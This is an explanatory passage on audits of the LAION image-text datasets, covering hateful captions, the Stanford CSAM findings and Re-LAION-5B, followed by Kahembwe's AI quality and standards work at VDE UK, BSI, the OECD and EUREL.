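*Into the LAION's Den* (2023), by Birhane, Prabhu and three new co-authors, tested whether a larger LAION dataset was also worse. It is the source of the 0.298% figure for hostile captions in LAION-400M, and its first version was titled *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023). The team compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, by taking 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets. The hate speech detector gave every caption a probability for each of its three categories, and the team counted a caption as hostile if any probability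 was above 0.5.

| Dataset | Captions sampled | Share flagged | 95% confidence interval | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% | about 1.2 million |
| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% | about 8 million |

(The implied totals are calculated here from the flagged shares and the sizes of the datasets.)

The flagged share rose by about 15%. Birhane and colleagues report a more cautious figure of around 12%, which compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The rise is statistically clear but small in absolute terms, at 46 extra flagged captions in every 100,000. The total number of flagged captions grew mostly because there were more captions.

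This is evidence against the hope that noise fades as data grows, but it does not show that size caused the increase. LAION had also loosened its CLIP cut-off, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have used worse parts of Common Crawl. The comparison covers only two datasets and one detector, so their conclusion that "scale exacerbates hateful content" is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports.

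The comparison more directly supports another of the 2021 warnings, about filters that check only images. The detector classed as hateful about 6% of captions on images that LAION's score marked as explicit, and 0.24% of captions on the rest. Removing explicit images therefore removes some hateful captions, but leaves those attached to harmless pictures.

### The Stanford report and the withdrawal

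David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, confirmed the most serious of the 2021 concerns in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

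Thiel explained the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team started with the images LAION had labelled most likely to be explicit, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then searched for images that CLIP scored as similar to the confirmed ones, and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates. They also used a classifier that can detect abuse images not yet in any database, and a list of exact fingerprints from a US child protection organisation. The researchers did not view the images themselves.

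Thiel called LAION's labels "definitely helpful" to the Stanford study. LAION had improved those labels partly in response to the 2021 audit, so the audit probably contributed to the study in a small, indirect way. But Thiel did not present the audit as proof of what the study found, and described earlier evidence of abuse images in the dataset as "effectively anecdotal".

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M before Stanford published the report. In its statement, LAION (2023) said it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and had filtered its datasets before release. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) quotes an earlier message in which LAION's lead engineer told a researcher that the group had tried to remove illegal images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

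The episode supports both sides of the argument about retraction. Thiel could study LAION-5B only because it was open. Like the 2021 authors, he suspected that closed datasets had similar problems and wanted outsiders to be able to audit them. Withdrawing the dataset could not undo its release. Stability AI had made newer versions of Stable Diffusion safer, but people still had an older one on their own computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre told O'Brien and Hadero.

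But Thiel also thought that LAION should not have released such a dataset openly without much more rigorous checks, and that it belonged in a research operation, if anywhere. His view is closer to the research-only release that Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had asked for than to LAION's open release.

It is less clear whether Thiel's report supports the warning about model weights. The report says the abuse images probably influenced models trained on them, and that repeated copies could reinforce images of particular victims. But it also says that a model can combine what it has learned about children and about adult pornography, so its ability to generate abuse images does not prove that it memorised any.

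### The cleaned version

On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. Child protection groups and Thiel had supplied fingerprints of known or suspected abuse material, and LAION compared them with fingerprints it already had for the images in LAION-5B. Without opening any of the links, it removed the 2,236 that matched, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated.

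Thiel had warned that publishing a cleaned copy could be dangerous, because anyone could compare it with the original and get a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other pairs to hide the illegal links among them. One cleaned version drops about 65 million pairs with high explicit-image scores and suspicious captions. The other, "research-safe", drops about 176 million pairs to remove most NSFW images as well.

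LAION's count of 2,236 links to suspected abuse material covers only images that its partner organisations already knew about, and the exact fingerprints LAION relied on stop matching if an image changes even slightly. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls this number an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands. Thiel had guessed that the true number was two to five times what the Stanford team found. LAION is right, however, that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024.

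LAION also complained that it had learned of the Stanford findings from a journalist only a day before publication, which delayed its response. The complaint is fair, but LAION itself concluded that current filters alone "are not reliable enough" to keep abuse material out of web-scale data. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had made much the same point about LAION's filtering three years earlier.

The new release comes closer to their recommendation. Users must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research before downloading it. LAION strongly advises against industrial use, but the Apache 2.0 licence still permits commercial use. LAION does not say that the 2021 paper influenced these conditions.

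### Since 2025

Researchers are using the dataset again. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) uses a subset of Re-LAION-5B to train image generators to follow instructions more closely. On its *News & releases* page, LAION has also announced a web-scale audio collection and an open video dataset of 13 million hours, which is far too much for people to check by watching.

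Other web-scale datasets have similar problems. Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that also comes from Common Crawl. They found identity documents, job applications and recognisable faces there, even though the curators had used software to blur faces.

The main change for private datasets is in the law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Companies whose models were already on the market then have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main public datasets they used and the web domains they took the most content from. A summary could reveal that a company had trained on Re-LAION-5B, but it would not let an outsider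 search the company's private images for "nun" or "aunty", as Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe did with LAION-400M.

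## Work on AI and robotics standards at VDE UK

Since the doctorate, Kahembwe has worked mainly on technical standards, which are agreed specifications for checking a product or process. An undated biography on the OECD's website lists Kahembwe as chief executive of VDE UK, AI architect of the VDE group, and chief AI officer of the AI Quality and Testing Hub, a company that VDE and the German state of Hesse founded. EUREL (2026), a federation of European electrical engineering associations, lists the same posts on a page dated 30 July 2026.

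Neither biography gives a start date for any of Kahembwe's posts. The programme for VDE's *AI Quality Summit* (2023) lists Kahembwe as "AI Enterprise Architect and CEO UK", so Kahembwe had both VDE jobs by 12 December 2023. The Hub dates from December 2022, so the post there began then or later. An undated EUREL document that describes the EU's AI Act as still under negotiation includes a speaker biography mentioning the Hub post, so Kahembwe probably had it by the end of 2023.

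EUREL's 2026 page seems to reuse this older biography, including a misspelling of "vehicle", so it is weaker evidence that Kahembwe still holds all three posts than its date suggests. The page separately lists VDE UK as Kahembwe's affiliation, so the evidence is strongest for that post.

### VDE and the AI Quality and Testing Hub

VDE is the German Association for Electrical, Electronic and Information Technologies. It has more than 2,000 employees and 100,000 volunteer experts, according to VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026). It is a nonprofit whose purposes include accident prevention and consumer protection, according to its entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament. One part of VDE writes standards, another tests and certifies products, and the Hub handles AI quality, according to VDE's AI page.

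According to VDE (2022), VDE and Hesse were setting up the Hub to help manufacturers improve their AI products and prove their quality to buyers. Sebastian Hallensleben, then VDE's head of digitalisation and AI, told VDE's magazine that AI had no recognised quality criteria, no testing tools and no standards to certify against. Neural networks were also hard to test because nobody could be sure what was happening inside them. In Hallensleben's example, a few small stickers on a stop sign can make a car's software read it as a 50 km/h sign.

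The example shows what a standard for robustness would have to specify. Suppose a system reads 98% of clean signs correctly and 93% of signs with stickers. Whether it passes depends on what counts as a sticker, how large a drop is acceptable and how many signs the tester tries. The margin of error for a measured accuracy p on n signs is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 93% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 signs and 5 points on 100 signs, which is as large as the drop. Without agreed answers to these questions, two laboratories could test the same system and reach opposite verdicts.

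Besides robustness, VDE's *Focus on the quality of artificial intelligence* (2023) names resilience, performance, traceability, transparency and security among the qualities the Hub looks at. Rammensee (2023), the Hub's managing director at the time, adds data protection and freedom from discrimination in the slides *AI Quality and Testing Hub*. According to the slides, the Hub offers companies audits, testing tools, training and help with regulation. The slides also recommend checks after a product's release, because the data it processes in use can drift away from its training data.

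Rammensee also planned a public ranking of large language models for European businesses. It would have compared models such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Llama 2 on factual correctness and robustness, using tests based on HELM, a Stanford University benchmark suite. The slides show only a mock-up, so they are not evidence that any models were tested.

Joachim Bürkle became the Hub's managing director on 1 July 2026. The Hub has launched the AI Quality Testing Framework, a product for testing the trustworthiness and security of "AI models of all kinds". VDE's announcement says Bürkle's task is to establish the framework on the market, which suggests the product has few customers so far. The announcement gives no test results and does not mention Kahembwe.

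The Hub offers its services to companies that choose to use them, so it is not the kind of independent auditor that Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe called for in 2021. It is also not fully separate from VDE, because the deputy chair of VDE's executive board chairs the Hub's supervisory board.

### Committee seats

According to the OECD biography, Kahembwe chairs AMT/10, the robotics committee of the British Standards Institution (BSI), and is a member of ART/1, its AI committee. BSI is the UK's national standards body. According to the UK government's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), it also represents the country in ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, and in CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts. A BSI committee can therefore both work on British standards and decide the UK's position on international and European drafts.

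The same people often work at both levels. A Royal Academy of Engineering speaker biography describes an engineer who belongs to AMT/10, chairs its subcommittee on robot ethics and leads an ISO working group on the safety of service robots. Another member, Jane Byford of BAE Systems, has worked on safety standards for industrial robots with Britain's workplace safety regulator, according to BSI's *Get the latest expert insights on robotics standardization* (2025).

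The chair of such a committee guides the discussion towards agreement but cannot write a standard alone. Who takes part still matters, and the UK government warns in its strategy that industry trends, national ambitions and "even individual interests" often determine the outcome.

Kahembwe also belongs to a CEN-CENELEC working group on digital sovereignty, a term that usually means a region's control over the digital technology it depends on. The biographies give only the group's name. Such a group can prepare drafts or advice, but the national members vote on whether to adopt a European standard.

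The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Kahembwe as a business representative in three of its expert groups:

- AI Futures, on how the technology may develop
- AI Risk and Accountability, on managing risks and deciding who answers for them
- AI Incidents, on cases in which AI systems cause harm or come close to it

These groups advise governments and have no power to impose rules on companies.

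The biographies disagree about one more seat, on a motor vehicle working group. The OECD page says that Kahembwe sits on this group "at the EU Commission" and then names an OECD working group on AI tools and accountability. Both EUREL biographies place the motor vehicle group at the OECD. The OECD page is almost certainly right. EUREL's sentence is almost the same but leaves out the words between the first group and "OECD", probably through a copying error, which merges the two groups.

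As of July 2026 Kahembwe also chairs EUREL's Committee on Digital Resilience and Technology Sovereignty. The committee's aims include making digital systems more secure, reducing Europe's dependence on critical technology from elsewhere, and helping companies meet new regulations. It also aims to address the risks of bots and deceptive AI-generated content, which is the aim closest to Kahembwe's earlier research on generated video. EUREL does not report any results yet.

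### From a draft to a check on a product

A working group of experts usually drafts an ISO standard and revises it as national bodies send comments. The national bodies then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For a robotics standard, a committee such as AMT/10 would decide Britain's comments and vote.

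British standards can also be purely national. BS 8611, which is in AMT/10's field, is a guide to the ethical design of robots that BSI revised in 2023. It covers robots for industry, personal care, services and medicine, and BSI (2024) lists bias, job losses and risks to safety and privacy among the harms designers should consider. For example, the designers of a robot that helps people at home might identify its camera as a threat to privacy. They could then make the camera switch off in bedrooms and test that it does.

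BS 8611 can change a product in this way, but it does not lead to a certificate. BSI publishes it as a guide, a set of recommendations with which a manufacturer cannot claim formal compliance. The biographies do not say when Kahembwe became chair, so it is unclear whether Kahembwe had any part in the 2023 revision.

A German standard for low-risk AI shows the remaining steps. The Hub helped to develop it, though it did not come from Kahembwe's committees. In November 2023 MISSION KI, a programme of Germany's digital ministry, appointed six organisations, including VDE and the Hub, to create a voluntary quality seal for AI. The others were testing companies, a research institute and the accounting firm PwC. The standard and an online testing portal for companies followed in November 2025, according to VDE's *MISSION KI*.

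VDE now offers to check companies' products against the standard, so that providers can show customers that a system is safe and reliable (*Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). VDE says its standards and test procedures make qualities such as fairness, robustness and human oversight "measurable and comparable".

A weakness of this arrangement is that VDE helped write the standard and now earns money from evaluations against it. Organisations that write standards often test products too, and they have the expertise to do it well. But VDE has a commercial reason to want a standard that many companies can pass, so a buyer should ask who else has checked the results.

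### Standards for the EU AI Act

A voluntary standard can also have legal effect. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, among other things, but leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. Once the European Commission formally recognises such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company can choose another method, but it must then show that the method meets those requirements.

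CEN and CENELEC assigned the drafting of these standards to a joint committee, JTC 21. In October 2024, two months after the Act came into force, 140 experts from 24 countries were working on the standards, according to VDE's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Hallensleben, Kahembwe's colleague at VDE, chaired the committee at that time.

Kahembwe's connection to this work is less direct. BSI votes on European standards, so a member of its AI committee may help shape the British position on JTC 21's drafts. None of his biographies mentions that he sat on JTC 21 or helped write the standards.

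### Public appearances since 2022

Kahembwe has spoken at several events on AI quality, but the programmes list only the speakers and subjects, not Kahembwe's views on AI risk, testing or regulation. Statements by Hallensleben or Rammensee are not evidence of those views.

Kahembwe moderated the finance session at the first AI Quality Summit on 2 November 2022, according to VDE's programme. The speakers included a finance professor and representatives of the chipmaker Nvidia and of Giskard, which makes tools for testing AI.

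At the second summit, on 12 December 2023, Kahembwe was one of four speakers in a session on the quality of generative AI. Two of the others ran companies that test AI systems, and the fourth was a professor of software engineering. Hallensleben moderated the discussion.

On 22 October 2024, Kahembwe, a critic of LAION-400M, joined a panel in Frankfurt on current problems in AI quality and safety. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, 2024) lists Patrick Schramowski as another panellist. Schramowski was a co-author of the paper on LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, and had led the development of Q16, LAION's tool for finding disturbing images. According to VDE's report on the summit, the experts there discussed standards for AI regulation and a framework for data quality, but the report does not record who argued for what.
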